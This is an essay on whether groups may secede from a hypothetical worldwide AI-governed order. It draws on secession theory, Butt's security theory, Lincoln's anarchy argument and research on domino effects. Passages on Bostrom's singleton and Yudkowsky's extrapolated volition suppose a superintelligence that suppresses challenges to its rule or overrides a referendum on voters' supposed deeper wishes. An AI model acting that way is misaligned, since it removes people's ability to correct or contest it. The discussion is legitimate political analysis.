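# Security, anarchy and rival-capability objections to letting groups leave an AI-governed order

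## What a right to secede is and what leaving an AI-governed order would mean

Secession is when a group leaves an existing political order, taking territory with it, to govern itself. Norway left its union with Sweden without violence in 1905, but Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s set off a war with mass killing. Governments usually resist secession and have long argued that it endangers the people who stay behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* describes it as a topic philosophers neglected until fairly recently, and finds every major theory still incomplete.

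The question of secession changes if the government is an AI. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI-governed order is a political order, possibly a worldwide one, in which a superintelligence holds final power to make or enforce the rules. No such order exists, but people who build AI now publicly debate whether one should. If one came about, some group would probably want to leave.

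### Secession, emigration and revolution

Secessionists renounce their duty to obey the state's laws, but unlike emigrants, they stay where they are and take land that the state claims. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer pressed this point in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows her. Anyone who defends a right to secede therefore has to explain why the land should go with the people, whereas a defender of free emigration does not.

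Revolutionaries want to replace the government of the whole country, whereas secessionists leave that government in power over a smaller country. The remainder is the people, territory and institutions that stay in the old order.

Some break-ups only resemble secession in this sense. Czechoslovakia's leaders agreed to divide the state in two, and Malaysia expelled Singapore. Some secessions are consensual, through negotiation or a constitutional procedure. The hard case is unilateral secession, where a group leaves without the state's agreement or constitutional authorization. This kind most often ends in bloodshed. "Exit" here means secession by a group, not the emigration of individuals.

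### Two ambiguities in "a right to secede"

A group's right to secede may be only a permission, meaning that the group does nothing wrong by trying. Everyone else remains free to try to stop it, just as two people may both run for the last seat on a train without either having to hold back for the other. A claim-right is stronger because it puts others, including the state that loses the territory, under a duty not to interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers writing on secession rarely draw this distinction explicitly, and when they appeal to intuitions about imagined cases, it is often unclear which kind of right those intuitions support.

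The difference between a permission to leave and a claim-right to leave would matter a great deal under an AI-governed order. A permission has some value against an opponent who might lose, but it would have almost none against a superintelligence, so a group that wanted to leave would need the claim-right.

The other ambiguity is how strong the right is. An absolute right to secede would bind others whatever the consequences. Hardly anyone could defend one, since neighbours would have to stand aside even if a departure dragged them into war. A pro tanto right holds unless a strong enough consideration defeats it. This reading is more sensible, and it requires whoever wants to refuse exit to name the defeating consideration. But until somebody lists the considerations that would defeat the right, the group cannot tell how much protection it gives them.

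### Three theories of who may secede

In remedial theories, secession is a last resort against serious and persistent injustice, much as revolution was in older political thought. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose version is the best known, lists three such injustices: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent breach of agreements that gave a minority self-government. The reasoning is that if a state is entitled to its territory because it provides justice to the people there, only a grave failure of justice can cancel that entitlement. A group with no such grievance may still have a good case for autonomy inside the state, but it has no right to leave unilaterally.

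Plebiscitary theories do not require a grievance. In *A Theory of Secession*, the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman defends the right of any group to leave if a majority in the territory votes to go, the group is willing and able to run a functioning state, and its departure would not cripple the state it leaves. The last two conditions make up the viability proviso. A departure that left the remaining state unable to protect its people would presumably fail it. Wellman also argues from the function of states. They may coerce people because they secure peace and basic rights, and they need continuous territory to do so. If a state and one of its regions can each manage without the other, the region's residents should decide whether it leaves. Wellman is not enthusiastic about secession itself, and compares his position to that of someone who defends no-fault divorce while thinking that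 couples separate too often.

Nationalist theories, also called ascriptivist theories, give the right to secede to nations or distinct peoples as such. Their defenders argue that a nation needs a state to protect its character, or that democracy and the sharing of wealth work only among people who regard one another as fellow nationals. The standard reply is that almost every state contains several nations, often with claims to the same territory, so a general right of this kind would invite endless conflict. David Miller, a leading defender of national self-determination, argues only that nations have a "strong claim" to a state, which other considerations may outweigh.

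### What an AI-governed order would be

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the most useful description of an AI-governed order. It uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart.

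Bostrom's note does not mention secession, but his definition implies that nobody could leave a singleton by force. In practice, any group that wanted to leave would need the singleton's permission, however strong the group's moral claim. Bostrom also says that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. By the same reasoning, a singleton would cease to be one if a region had full sovereignty and the means to defend it. To remain a singleton, it could grant independence only within limits that it continued to enforce.

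A singleton could also withhold independence for a very long time. Bostrom thinks it might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He also points out that in a world of many states, people can emigrate from a failing country, other states can intervene, and a flourishing neighbour can inspire reform. If a singleton turned out badly, there would be no other states to make any of this possible. People could therefore leave a worldwide AI-governed order only by seceding, since they would have nowhere to emigrate to.

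A singleton need not be oppressive or even conspicuous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, while people otherwise run their own affairs. A region under such an order might already have its own laws, schools and taxes, so it would have little to secede from except the security rules.

The description also has to cover what the superintelligence would use its power for, and the best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and cares about what Fred wants will not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should treat humanity similarly. It would act on "our wish if we knew more,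 thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be, to the extent that different people's wishes would agree under those conditions. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the plan only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

A referendum would not necessarily decide the matter in such a system. Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense is not a majority vote, and a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. An AI on this design could look at a vote for independence and conclude that the voters would have chosen otherwise had they understood the consequences. Yudkowsky saw the danger in that reasoning, at least when humans use it. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody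 should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper will over Fred's protests. But he thought that "different precautions apply" to machines. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. It is hard to say which side of a secession dispute this favours, because the thing being prevented could be either a dangerous departure or the superintelligence's rule over the region.

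### The dispute of November 2026

For most of the time since then, these were questions for specialists. On 11 November 2026, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described how common one answer had become among people who work on AI in San Francisco. In this answer, which they call "handover", humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. Teslo asked how most of humanity was supposed to give its consent.

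Two weeks later the argument reached the heads of the AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November, Mills (2026) wrote that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had defended human agency. Anthropic told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

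Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its story. Amodei also wrote, though not about secession, that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." Anyone who applied that principle to secession would find it hard to argue that security alone justified keeping a region from leaving.

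On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four guardrails that Britain wants other countries to accept during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, went further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

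The debate has continued into December. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks every proposed alternative, except not building superintelligence at all, is worse or would collapse. If Mowshowitz is right, an AI-governed order could arrive without many people choosing it, and the terms on which they could leave would matter more.

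### What exists on leaving such an order

That dispute concerns whether humanity should enter an AI-governed order. Little writing deals directly with whether part of humanity could later secede from one. Among academic work, Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) comes close. Rost asks whether a superintelligence with limited governing authority could pass six tests that draw on political theory and AI safety research, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might repair two of these. The other two are that citizens could not follow their ruler's reasons and that they would live permanently under a power they could not effectively contest. Rost thinks these two call for new theory.

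Rost observes that no established literature directly addresses a governing role for a superintelligence. One of the six tests is whether the political community can correct the superintelligence or shut it down. Secession is a smaller demand, because one group leaves and the system goes on governing everyone else. It might therefore be possible where shutdown is not, or acceptable to people who would never vote for shutdown.

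Anyone arguing about leaving an AI-governed order has to borrow from the theory of secession, the ethics of using force against future dangers, the history of new states, and current proposals for international agreements on AI. Most of this material concerns human governments, so applying it to a superintelligent one is an inference.

### A region that votes to leave

Suppose a worldwide AI-governed order includes a region of two million people, about the population of Slovenia. Nobody has wronged them, but 70 percent vote to leave in a referendum. They want their own computing, a biotechnology industry and a small defence force.

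A remedial theorist would deny the group a unilateral right to secede because it has no grievance, but might offer autonomy instead. The vote easily meets Wellman's majority condition, and two million people are enough to staff courts and hospitals, so on his theory the remaining question is whether the rest of the order can still function. A nationalist would first ask whether these people form a nation, and nothing in the example indicates that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that every theory must also address people like the 30 percent who voted to stay, and raises dual citizenship and compensation as possibilities.

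The order could make four objections to letting the region go. First, its departure would weaken the defence of those who stay. Second, a right to leave without a grievance has no natural stopping point short of anarchy. Third, even if this departure did no harm, it would encourage the next. Fourth, the region could use its computing power and laboratories to build dangerous AI or weapons, which is the rival-capability objection. States have made the first three objections for as long as regions have tried to leave them. The fourth would matter far more than it does today, because a small state with a dangerous enough AI or weapon might threaten everyone, and some philosophers hold that a group has no right to secede if the risk to outsiders is high enough.

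The order could also allow conditional exit, in which the region would become independent on terms that limit what it may build or do. The terms might, for instance, cap its computing power or place inspectors in its laboratories.

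## The objection that a departure weakens the defence of those who stay

A state that loses a region may lose a mountain frontier, a naval base, an oilfield and many of the people it taxes and recruits. It also gains a new neighbour, which may turn hostile or side with an old enemy. In *Secession and Security* (2017), the political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that fear of these dangers determines how states treat separatists.

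Butt's chapter *An External Security Theory of Secessionist Conflict* quotes leaders who had this fear. William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, said the Confederacy, like any other new state, would have to seek to expand, and asked which part of the continent could then expect to remain at peace. The Ottoman leader Enver Pasha feared that an Armenian state of five or six hundred thousand people would attract Armenians from America and elsewhere until it had millions, and would then be a worse enemy than Russia. He concluded that "the formation of even the smallest Armenian government must be prevented." The Ottoman campaign against Armenian separatism ended in genocide.

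A departure sometimes does endanger those who stay. Ethiopia accepted Eritrea's independence in 1993, and observers expected the two countries to live in peace. Five years later Eritrea attacked Ethiopia over a border dispute, and between 70,000 and 200,000 people died in two years.

### How much of the objection philosophers accept

Even very permissive writers on secession leave some room for this argument. The philosopher Harry Beran held that a state has no enforceable moral claims on people except those they have freely consented to. It follows, as Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, explains, that if most of a group wants to leave, the state should normally let it. But in 1984 Beran also listed six conditions that may justify a refusal:

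- the group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state;
- it will not let its own sub-groups secede in turn;
- it wants to exploit or oppress a sub-group that cannot leave;
- its departure would create an enclave;
- its territory is culturally, economically or militarily essential to the existing state;
- its territory holds a disproportionate share of the state's economic resources.

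The force of the defence condition depends largely on how strictly one reads "essential". A harbour can be useful to a navy without being essential, and a state that could lease it back or build another would have a weak case for keeping the whole region. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Beran's starting point. If people owe the state only what they have agreed to, it is unclear why its military needs should bind them. Webb, who is not writing about defence, points out that parents and doctors have duties that do not rest on consent, because other people depend on them. People who have built their defences along a frontier might depend in a similar way on those who live there. That could support a duty not to leave them suddenly exposed, but it hardly supports a duty to stay for ever.

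According to Tomasi's review, *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, Allen Buchanan argued in his 1991 book on secession that a group may secede to save its members from extermination by the state. In Buchanan's argument, the need for self-defence gives the group a claim to territory even if it had no earlier title to the land. He based the argument on the case of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to keep a sanctuary in German-occupied Poland.

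If a threat to survival can entitle a group to take land, it can presumably also entitle a state to keep land. But the state would have to meet the same standard, and very few departures threaten those who stay with anything like extermination. A government that only had a longer border to patrol could not rely on this argument.

The viability proviso already covers most of the sound part of the objection, since a remaining state that could not defend itself could no longer do what Wellman thinks states are for. But the proviso does not protect a state's rank. A state that falls from strongest in its region to second strongest can still guard its borders and run its courts, so on Wellman's view it must accept the loss.

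A hostile neighbour is harder to account for. It is fairly easy to judge whether the remainder could defend itself the day after a split, but the danger may take ten years to appear. Butt's theory starts from governments' worry about what could happen in those years.

### Why states fight to keep territory

Independence gives a group its own army, control of its taxes and trade, membership of international organisations and sometimes a wave of immigrants from its diaspora. The state it leaves becomes weaker against its existing rivals. According to Butt, India's material capabilities were 4.6 times Pakistan's in 1970 and 6.7 times in 1972, after Pakistan lost its eastern half in 1971.

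This shift creates what scholars of war call a commitment problem. Suppose a state would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war against a region today, but only a 60 percent chance once the region had spent ten years building an army. The region may promise never to attack, and may mean it, but nobody can hold a sovereign state to that promise. The government does better to fight now if it thinks war will come sooner or later, but the fall from 90 to 60 percent matters very little if it thinks war is very unlikely.

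In Butt's theory, the government's response then depends on whether it expects a war. It expects one with the new state if the separatists' identity is opposed to its own national identity, as when a state defines itself by race and a racial minority wants to leave. It expects one with existing rivals if its region has a history of war. Either expectation is enough to make it use force, so only a government that expects neither war will consider letting the separatists go, which is why peaceful secessions are rare.

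How much force the government uses depends on how much help it thinks the separatists get from abroad. If they get only money, sympathy or a refuge across the border, Butt expects arrests, bans and beatings. If they get weapons and training, he expects the government to send in the army. If a foreign power fights alongside them, he expects indiscriminate violence against civilians. Foreign help makes rebels harder to defeat and makes leaders and soldiers feel betrayed, and Butt thinks this sense of betrayal explains the worst atrocities.

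### Bengal, Assam and Kashmir

In Pakistan's 1970 election the Awami League, which wanted much greater autonomy for East Pakistan, won 160 of the 162 eastern seats and a majority in parliament. The army and the leading western politician, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, kept it out of power. On 25 March 1971 soldiers attacked Dhaka and other population centres. Butt estimates that many hundreds of thousands of people died in the nine-month war that followed, and he calls the army's campaign genocide.

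Pakistan's commanders believed that the Bengali movement was colluding with India. They were wrong in March 1971, and some of their own officials in the East had told them so. Indian military support began in May, after the killing had started.

The strategic case for holding East Pakistan was also weaker than the commanders' conduct suggests. Their doctrine was that the defence of the East lay in the West, where they stationed most of their forces. During the 1965 war with India, Pakistan had only one relatively weak division and fifteen jets in the East. It is hard to call the territory militarily essential to a government that left it so lightly defended. The East's population mattered more than its territory, since it made up 56 percent of Pakistanis, but Pakistan lost that entire population because of the crackdown.

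India's treatment of Assam and Kashmir allows a comparison within a single state. India feared both China and Pakistan and would not let either region leave. The armed separatists in Assam had little foreign help beyond a handful of bases in Myanmar, a much weaker country than India. India left them to the state government for years, and when it sent in the army in the early 1990s, it kept the operations short and continued to offer talks to moderates. Kashmir, however, was the main territory in dispute between India and Pakistan, which had already fought over it twice. India turned to mass repression there almost at once, in the winter of 1989–90.

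### Norway and Czechoslovakia

Sweden and Norway shared a king from 1814 but kept separate armies. In 1895 Sweden threatened force and made Norway back down in a dispute over Norway's right to its own consuls. Norway then bought warships and built forts along the border, and in 1905 its parliament declared the union dissolved. Sweden briefly considered invading but decided to negotiate, on condition that Norway hold a referendum, demolish the border forts and accept a demilitarised zone. *Sweden*, a Swedish historical and statistical handbook, adds that the settlement included an arbitration treaty.

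Butt attributes the peaceful result partly to Scandinavia's unusually safe surroundings, though the people involved may not have felt very safe. According to the Royal House of Norway's *Withdrawal from the union*, Norwegian men voted for dissolution by 368,208 to 184, but both countries mobilised troops during the talks and there was "a very real danger of war." *War or peace?*, a page marking the centenary, describes something of an arms race that summer. This suggests that the terms of the settlement contributed at least as much to the peace as the safe surroundings did. Norway's new weapons made an invasion unattractive to Sweden, which could tolerate Norwegian independence once Norway agreed to pull down the forts. Such terms do not always work. Palestinian leaders accepted in the 1990s that a future Palestinian state should have no army, and Butt notes that this brought them no closer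 to statehood.

Czechoslovakia is a weaker test because its leaders divided the country by agreement, but it shows what a government does when it sees no danger. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Soviet troops had gone home. At the time of the split, about 95 percent of the country's combat aircraft, 70 percent of its main battle tanks and all its anti-tank helicopters were stationed in the Czech lands. The two sides divided movable equipment roughly two to one in favour of the Czechs, in line with population. The Czechs also stopped paying Slovakia a subsidy of about $1 billion a year. Participants and close observers told Butt that the negotiators never discussed security. The new Czech army was a tenth of the size of the old joint one.

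### Doubts about the theory

In his concluding chapter, *Security and Separatism in the Contemporary World*, Butt concedes that his argument depends on the claim that separatists will use autonomy to demand more. If generous autonomy would satisfy them, force is a damaging mistake even for a state that fears for its security. He softened the claim in E-International Relations' *Interview* with him, where he said that autonomy can work when it comes out of ordinary democratic politics, with no threat of secession.

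Some cases fit Butt's theory badly. Israel used far more force against the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, than against the first. Greater foreign support would explain this under the theory, but the people Butt interviewed said that such support mattered little and pointed to deadlier Palestinian attacks and a more right-wing Israeli government. Spain has refused Catalan independence even though its neighbourhood is secure and it has no violent history with Catalonia that would suggest a future war. Butt says that his theory survives this case because he treats a feeling of safety as necessary but not sufficient for letting a region go.

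He also says that a state in a dangerous region making large concessions without a fight would refute his argument. Ethiopia's acceptance of Eritrean independence comes close, but does not quite fit because it followed decades of war. It still shows that a government in a violent part of the world can decide that keeping a territory is worse than letting it go.

### From explanation to justification

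Even if Butt is right about why states resist secession, they may have no right to do so. His theory concerns the threat that a government perceives, and in Bengal the perception was partly false. In the theory, a state that expects a war uses force to avoid fighting it from a weaker position. As a moral principle, this would justify too much. If fear of a war allowed a state to hold people against their will to avoid losing strength, it would also allow the state to annex an unwilling neighbour to gain strength. Webb reports that Wellman defends self-determination with a similar argument, that those who reject it may have to accept annexations that almost everyone thinks wrong.

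A state that claims self-defence should also have to show that no gentler measure would work. Butt suggests that outside powers could promise to protect a state that loses territory if it treats the separatists decently. He speculates that such an offer from the United States to Pakistan in 1971 might have prevented the genocide, though he doubts that governments will often make one. If a state can get such a promise, or if the new state will accept a demilitarised border, the argument from defence is much weaker.

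### A ruler that needs no particular territory

Extending Butt's theory to a superintelligence is an inference. The commitment problem arises because a state that is strong today may be much weaker tomorrow. If the ruler were a singleton in Bostrom's sense, a departure might only very slightly reduce its near-certain chance of winning a war. It would then have no reason to fight now to avoid a harder fight later. It would also have little use for mountains, garrisons or recruits if it could watch the whole planet and act anywhere on it.

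A worldwide order would have no foreign rivals to exploit the loss of a region or arm separatists, and the first region to leave would have nobody to ally with. That region would also be an enclave, since the order would govern everything around it. Read literally, Beran's condition about enclaves would therefore allow the order to refuse everyone who asked to leave. But Beran was writing for a world of many states. Here, as far as defence is concerned, being an enclave seems to be a reason to let a region leave, because the order could easily watch and blockade it.

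The objection is stronger if the order governs only part of the world, because a rival government, perhaps with a superintelligence of its own, could then gain the departing region's power stations, factories and computing. Its strength therefore depends on how far the ruler is ahead of everyone else. If a superintelligence justified its rule by saying that nobody could threaten the people under it, it could not easily argue that losing one province would leave them defenceless.

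Even a superintelligence with worldwide supremacy might depend on particular regions for chips and electricity. If one region held most of the factories for advanced chips, or powered the main data centres, its departure could reduce the ruler's ability to protect anyone. The same would be true if it contained a launch site or ground station that the order's satellites could not do without. Such regions are the nearest equivalent to Beran's militarily essential territory. But a superintelligence could probably build replacements elsewhere within some years, so this dependence would better justify delaying the departure, or leasing one site, than refusing it permanently. The case for refusal would be weaker still if the ruler had put the facilities there to make the region indispensable.

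If the region of two million people described earlier left, it would take about one in four thousand of the world's people. Nothing in the example suggests a history of violence between its people and the rest, and under a worldwide order it would have no foreign patron. By Butt's criteria, a human government in that position could safely negotiate. By Wellman's, the remainder could clearly still function. The region's small defence force might justify terms like the Swedish ones of 1905, but it would not justify forbidding independence.

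The order could refuse a departure on grounds of defence only if it could name something in the region that it could not do without. If the region made a component that no other factory could yet make, the order could reasonably ask for guaranteed supplies until it had built a second factory. If the region had nothing the order needed, the remaining security objection would be that the region might use its computing and laboratories to do harm after it left.

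## The objection that one departure leads to many and ends in anarchy

A government may refuse to let a region leave, even if it admits that losing that region would do it no harm, because other regions might ask next. People who make this objection usually combine three claims. The first is that whoever accepts a right to secede has no principled place to stop short of letting every household govern itself. The second is that if a minority may leave whenever it loses a vote, the threat of leaving will destroy majority rule. The third is that when one group succeeds in leaving, others become more likely to try. The first two claims can be tested by argument, but the third can be tested only against the historical record.

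### Lincoln's argument

In December 1860, as South Carolina prepared to leave the United States, the New York Tribune was willing to let the slave states go. The New York Times' *Peaceable Secession* replied that a state had no more right to secede from the Union than New York City had to leave New York State.

Abraham Lincoln made a general argument of this in his first inaugural address, on 4 March 1861. It runs roughly as follows:

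1. People who share a government will never all agree, so it cannot wait for unanimity.
2. When they disagree, either the majority or the minority must give way, and permanent rule by a minority is unacceptable.
3. A free people's only true sovereign is therefore a majority that constitutional limits restrain and that changes as opinion changes.
4. A minority that secedes rather than give way sets a precedent, and a minority of its own will one day use that precedent against it.
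5. Those who reject the majority principle are left with anarchy or despotism.

The National Park Service's *Secession Equals Anarchy* quotes Abraham Lincoln's conclusion that the central idea of secession is "the essence of anarchy". It also quotes his July 1861 message to Congress, in which he called secession a principle of disintegration on which no government could endure.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Secessionists need not reject majority rule, since they may only want to apply it within a smaller territory. The dispute is then about whose majority counts, and a vote cannot settle that, because somebody has to decide who may vote before anyone can count. (The Confederate states were badly placed to appeal to majorities of any kind. In South Carolina and Mississippi most of the population was enslaved and had no vote.)

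Lincoln's point about precedent is better, at least against people who claim a right to leave at will. Lacroix, Mitchener and Oosterlinck note in *Domino Secessions* (2023) that Virginia's northern and western counties broke away from it less than a year after it left the Union. Lincoln approved West Virginia's admission as a state because, he argued, secession in favour of the Constitution differed from secession against it. So he too thought it possible to accept one departure without accepting them all.

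### Limits on the right

Allen Buchanan replies that Lincoln's argument defeats only an unlimited right to secede. In Buchanan's theory, a group needs a serious grievance to have that right, so a region that leaves after a massacre sets no precedent for a region that has suffered nothing. A government that fears fragmentation can therefore reduce the number of groups with a right to leave by treating its minorities decently.

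International lawyers made a similar distinction in 1920, when the people of the Åland Islands asked to leave Finland and join Sweden. A commission of jurists wrote that letting minorities withdraw simply because they wished to would "inaugurate anarchy in international life". But both commissions on the dispute also accepted that secession might be justifiable as a last resort where a state failed to respect minority rights. Fearon's *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) cites the episode as evidence that lawyers understood early why a right to leave at will would be dangerous.

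Plebiscitary theorists cannot use Buchanan's reply, because they do not require a seceding group to have a grievance. Wellman relies on the viability proviso instead. A household cannot run courts or a police force, so on his view it has no right to secede, and secession would stop well before every individual became a state. In the chapter *Lincoln on Secession*, he tries to answer much of the opposition to his theory by working through Lincoln's arguments.

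Departures could still continue until there are thousands of small states. If two million people are enough for a working state, the world's eight billion could form about four thousand, compared with roughly two hundred today. If Iceland's population of about 400,000 is enough, they could form twenty thousand. An AI-governed order might lower the minimum viable population further. Small communities today lack judges, doctors and administrators, and capable AI systems might do all of these jobs for a town. If this inference is right, viability would rule out far fewer departures than it does now.

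The other half of the proviso, which protects the remainder, has an awkward consequence when many groups want to leave. Suppose a state has ten equal regions and needs six of them to function. The first four may leave, but the fifth may not, even though its case is equally good. This preserves the state, but it makes a region's right to leave depend on how early it asks, which gives every region a reason to hurry.

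### The threat to leave

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the democratic form of the objection in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that secession may sometimes be morally justified but thinks a democratic constitution should not include a right to secede. In his view, a constitution should encourage citizens to do the hard work of persuading one another on grounds of principle. A minority with a right to leave can go when it loses, or stay and use the threat of leaving as a veto.

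Suppose a region that pays a fifth of a country's taxes opposes a proposed carbon tax. If its threat to leave is credible, parliament has to consider what the departure would cost as well as whether the tax is a good idea. A poorer region with equally good arguments against the tax would get much less attention.

Buchanan answered that a constitution can restrict the right enough to make such threats rare. The United States Constitution permits its own amendment but requires a supermajority in Congress and another among the states. A right to secede could carry similar requirements, along with a waiting period, and Ethiopia's constitution contains a right restricted in this way. If the region in the example needed two-thirds of its voters on two occasions three years apart, a quarrel over one tax would rarely produce both majorities, and Parliament, knowing this, could ignore the threat.

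Hedges such as a three-year waiting period suit a right to leave that doesn't require a grievance, but a group fleeing persecution cannot wait that long. A constitution that used these hedges would need a faster route for people whom the state had seriously wronged.

Hedges also would not stop a region from using the threat to leave as a bargaining tool if 80 percent of its people had wanted to leave for decades. But Sunstein's objection is less persuasive in that case. People who lose a vote in a democracy can usually hope to win the next one, but some minorities can never expect to win. Lincoln's description of a majority that changes easily with opinion does not fit their situation, and a believable threat to leave may be their only way to be heard.

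Buchanan also pointed out that a right to leave can help a union to form. Regions that are unsure how a union will work may join only if they can leave. The same would presumably be true of an AI-governed order that people were free to join or refuse. Sunstein's objection also depends on there being majority rule to protect. If a superintelligence made the final decisions, the objection would apply only to whatever the superintelligence left to voters.

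### Whether one concession leads to another rebellion

States often fight long and expensive wars over land of little value, as Griffiths observes in *Who Counts?* (2017). The political scientist Barbara Walter explains these wars with a theory from economics, in which an established firm starts a ruinous price war with its first competitor to keep others out of the market. Similarly, a government with many minorities fights the first one that demands self-rule so that the rest will expect a fight.

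In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined every separatist movement between 1956 and 2002. She found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a group when the country contained many ethnic groups and when the land that might later be disputed was worth more in total. In her book *Reputation and Civil War*, she adds laboratory experiments with undergraduates and histories of Indonesia and the Philippines, and argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to warn its other minorities.

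These results show that governments act as though conceding to one group encourages others. The evidence conflicts on whether it does. Walter found that groups were more likely to take up arms after a government had made concessions to another group. Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined territorial concessions worldwide from 1989 to 2004 and found no evidence that they set off new separatist conflicts, either in the same country or across its borders.

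In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun (2018) tried to explain the disagreement. They asked whether an ethnic group was more likely to start a war over territory after another group in the same country had gained autonomy. They followed 723 groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and left out states with only one or two groups, where no domino effect is possible. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, and assumed that a concession's influence halved every three years.

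Granting autonomy before any fighting had no detectable effect, but granting it after fighting raised the risk of another war only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. For each of these groups, the risk rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the increase had almost disappeared after ten years. In a country with ten such groups, that would mean roughly one extra war in the first year for every four concessions.

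In the 1950s, Nehru's government in India gave new linguistic states only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups demanded states, but none organised an armed revolt. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi's government negotiated with extremists, and armed movements for autonomy spread through the north-east. In 1989, a leader of the Bodo rebels in Assam cited three earlier agreements with armed groups as proof that the government had approved their methods.

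Forsberg's data started in 1989, whereas Bormann and Savun found that autonomy concessions had their effect mostly before 1990. Forsberg also averaged across all groups, which hides an effect found only among excluded groups. Walter's data, by contrast, came from a collection that over-represents groups at risk of discrimination, which are the most likely to react.

Bormann and Savun's estimate for peaceful concessions is imprecise, so they may have missed a small effect. They also studied autonomy, not independence. Full independence is a greater gain and might inspire more imitation, but it is too rare to test easily in the same way.

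Demands for self-determination seem to spread more readily than wars. Cunningham and Sawyer (2017), in *Is Self-determination Contagious?*, used worldwide data from 1960 to 2005 and found that these demands spread within regions of the world. This is compatible with Forsberg's result, because a group can copy its neighbours' demands without taking up arms. A government that lets one region go should therefore expect more demands. That is a reason to refuse only if making or granting those demands would cause harm.

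### Rewarding violence

Fearon worries about outside powers dividing a country to end a civil war. If they step in once the killing is bad enough, separatist leaders elsewhere have a reason to make the killing that bad. Before the Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995, Kosovo's Albanians were divided between peaceful disobedience and armed revolt. The agreement gave the Bosnian Serb leadership something close to independence, and many Kosovars concluded that violence worked. The Kosovo Liberation Army then began a guerrilla campaign and deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and in 1999 NATO intervened on its side.

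The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann had dismissed this worry because he thought secession so harmful to those who try it that only desperate groups would. Fearon answers that the whole group rarely makes the decision. A small faction usually starts the war, and its leaders may end up running a state while ordinary people suffer most of the harm. There are also many possible imitators. Fearon counted 708 ethnic minorities that made up at least 1 percent of their country's population in the 1990s, and members of at least 100 of them had fought a significant rebellion between 1945 and 1998. He thinks the list can never be complete, because ambitious leaders can turn cultural differences into new national movements as long as nationhood is the way to get a state.

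Fearon also worries about the major powers. Since the 1950s they have mostly kept to a tacit bargain not to break up recognised states by force, which he compares to an arms control agreement. If they abandoned it, every state would have more reason to arm. Both of his arguments are objections to a policy of waiting for a war and then dividing the country, not to a departure that both sides accept after a peaceful vote.

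### Why several regions sometimes leave together

*Domino Secessions*, which the *Economic Journal* published in a revised version in January 2026, models how one departure can cause another. A region leaves if its expected benefit from leaving, *g*, exceeds its expected cost, *c(s)*, where *s* is the number of regions in the breakaway group. The cost falls as *s* rises, because a larger new country is cheaper to run per person and harder to punish.

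Suppose a region would lose 10 by leaving by itself, 7 if two regions left and 5 if three did, and that three regions expect to gain 11, 8 and 6 from leaving. The first region leaves because its gain exceeds its loss. The second would then lose only 7, so it leaves too, which lowers the loss to 5 for the third, and it also leaves. If the first region had expected to gain 9, none of them would have left.

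Lacroix and colleagues looked for these conditions in the weekly prices of American state bonds before and during the secession of 1860–61. After Lincoln's election, the yields that investors demanded on slave states' bonds rose by one to four percentage points. They rose by another four points on average when a state passed its ordinance of secession, so investors had not fully foreseen which states would secede. As more states left, yields fell on the bonds of those that had already seceded, presumably because the new confederacy looked more likely to survive. Yields on federal debt rose by 0.3 to 1 point.

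Bond prices reflect what investors believed and don't show why southern conventions voted as they did. The slave states also shared a motive and reacted to the same election, so several might have left even without the others' example.

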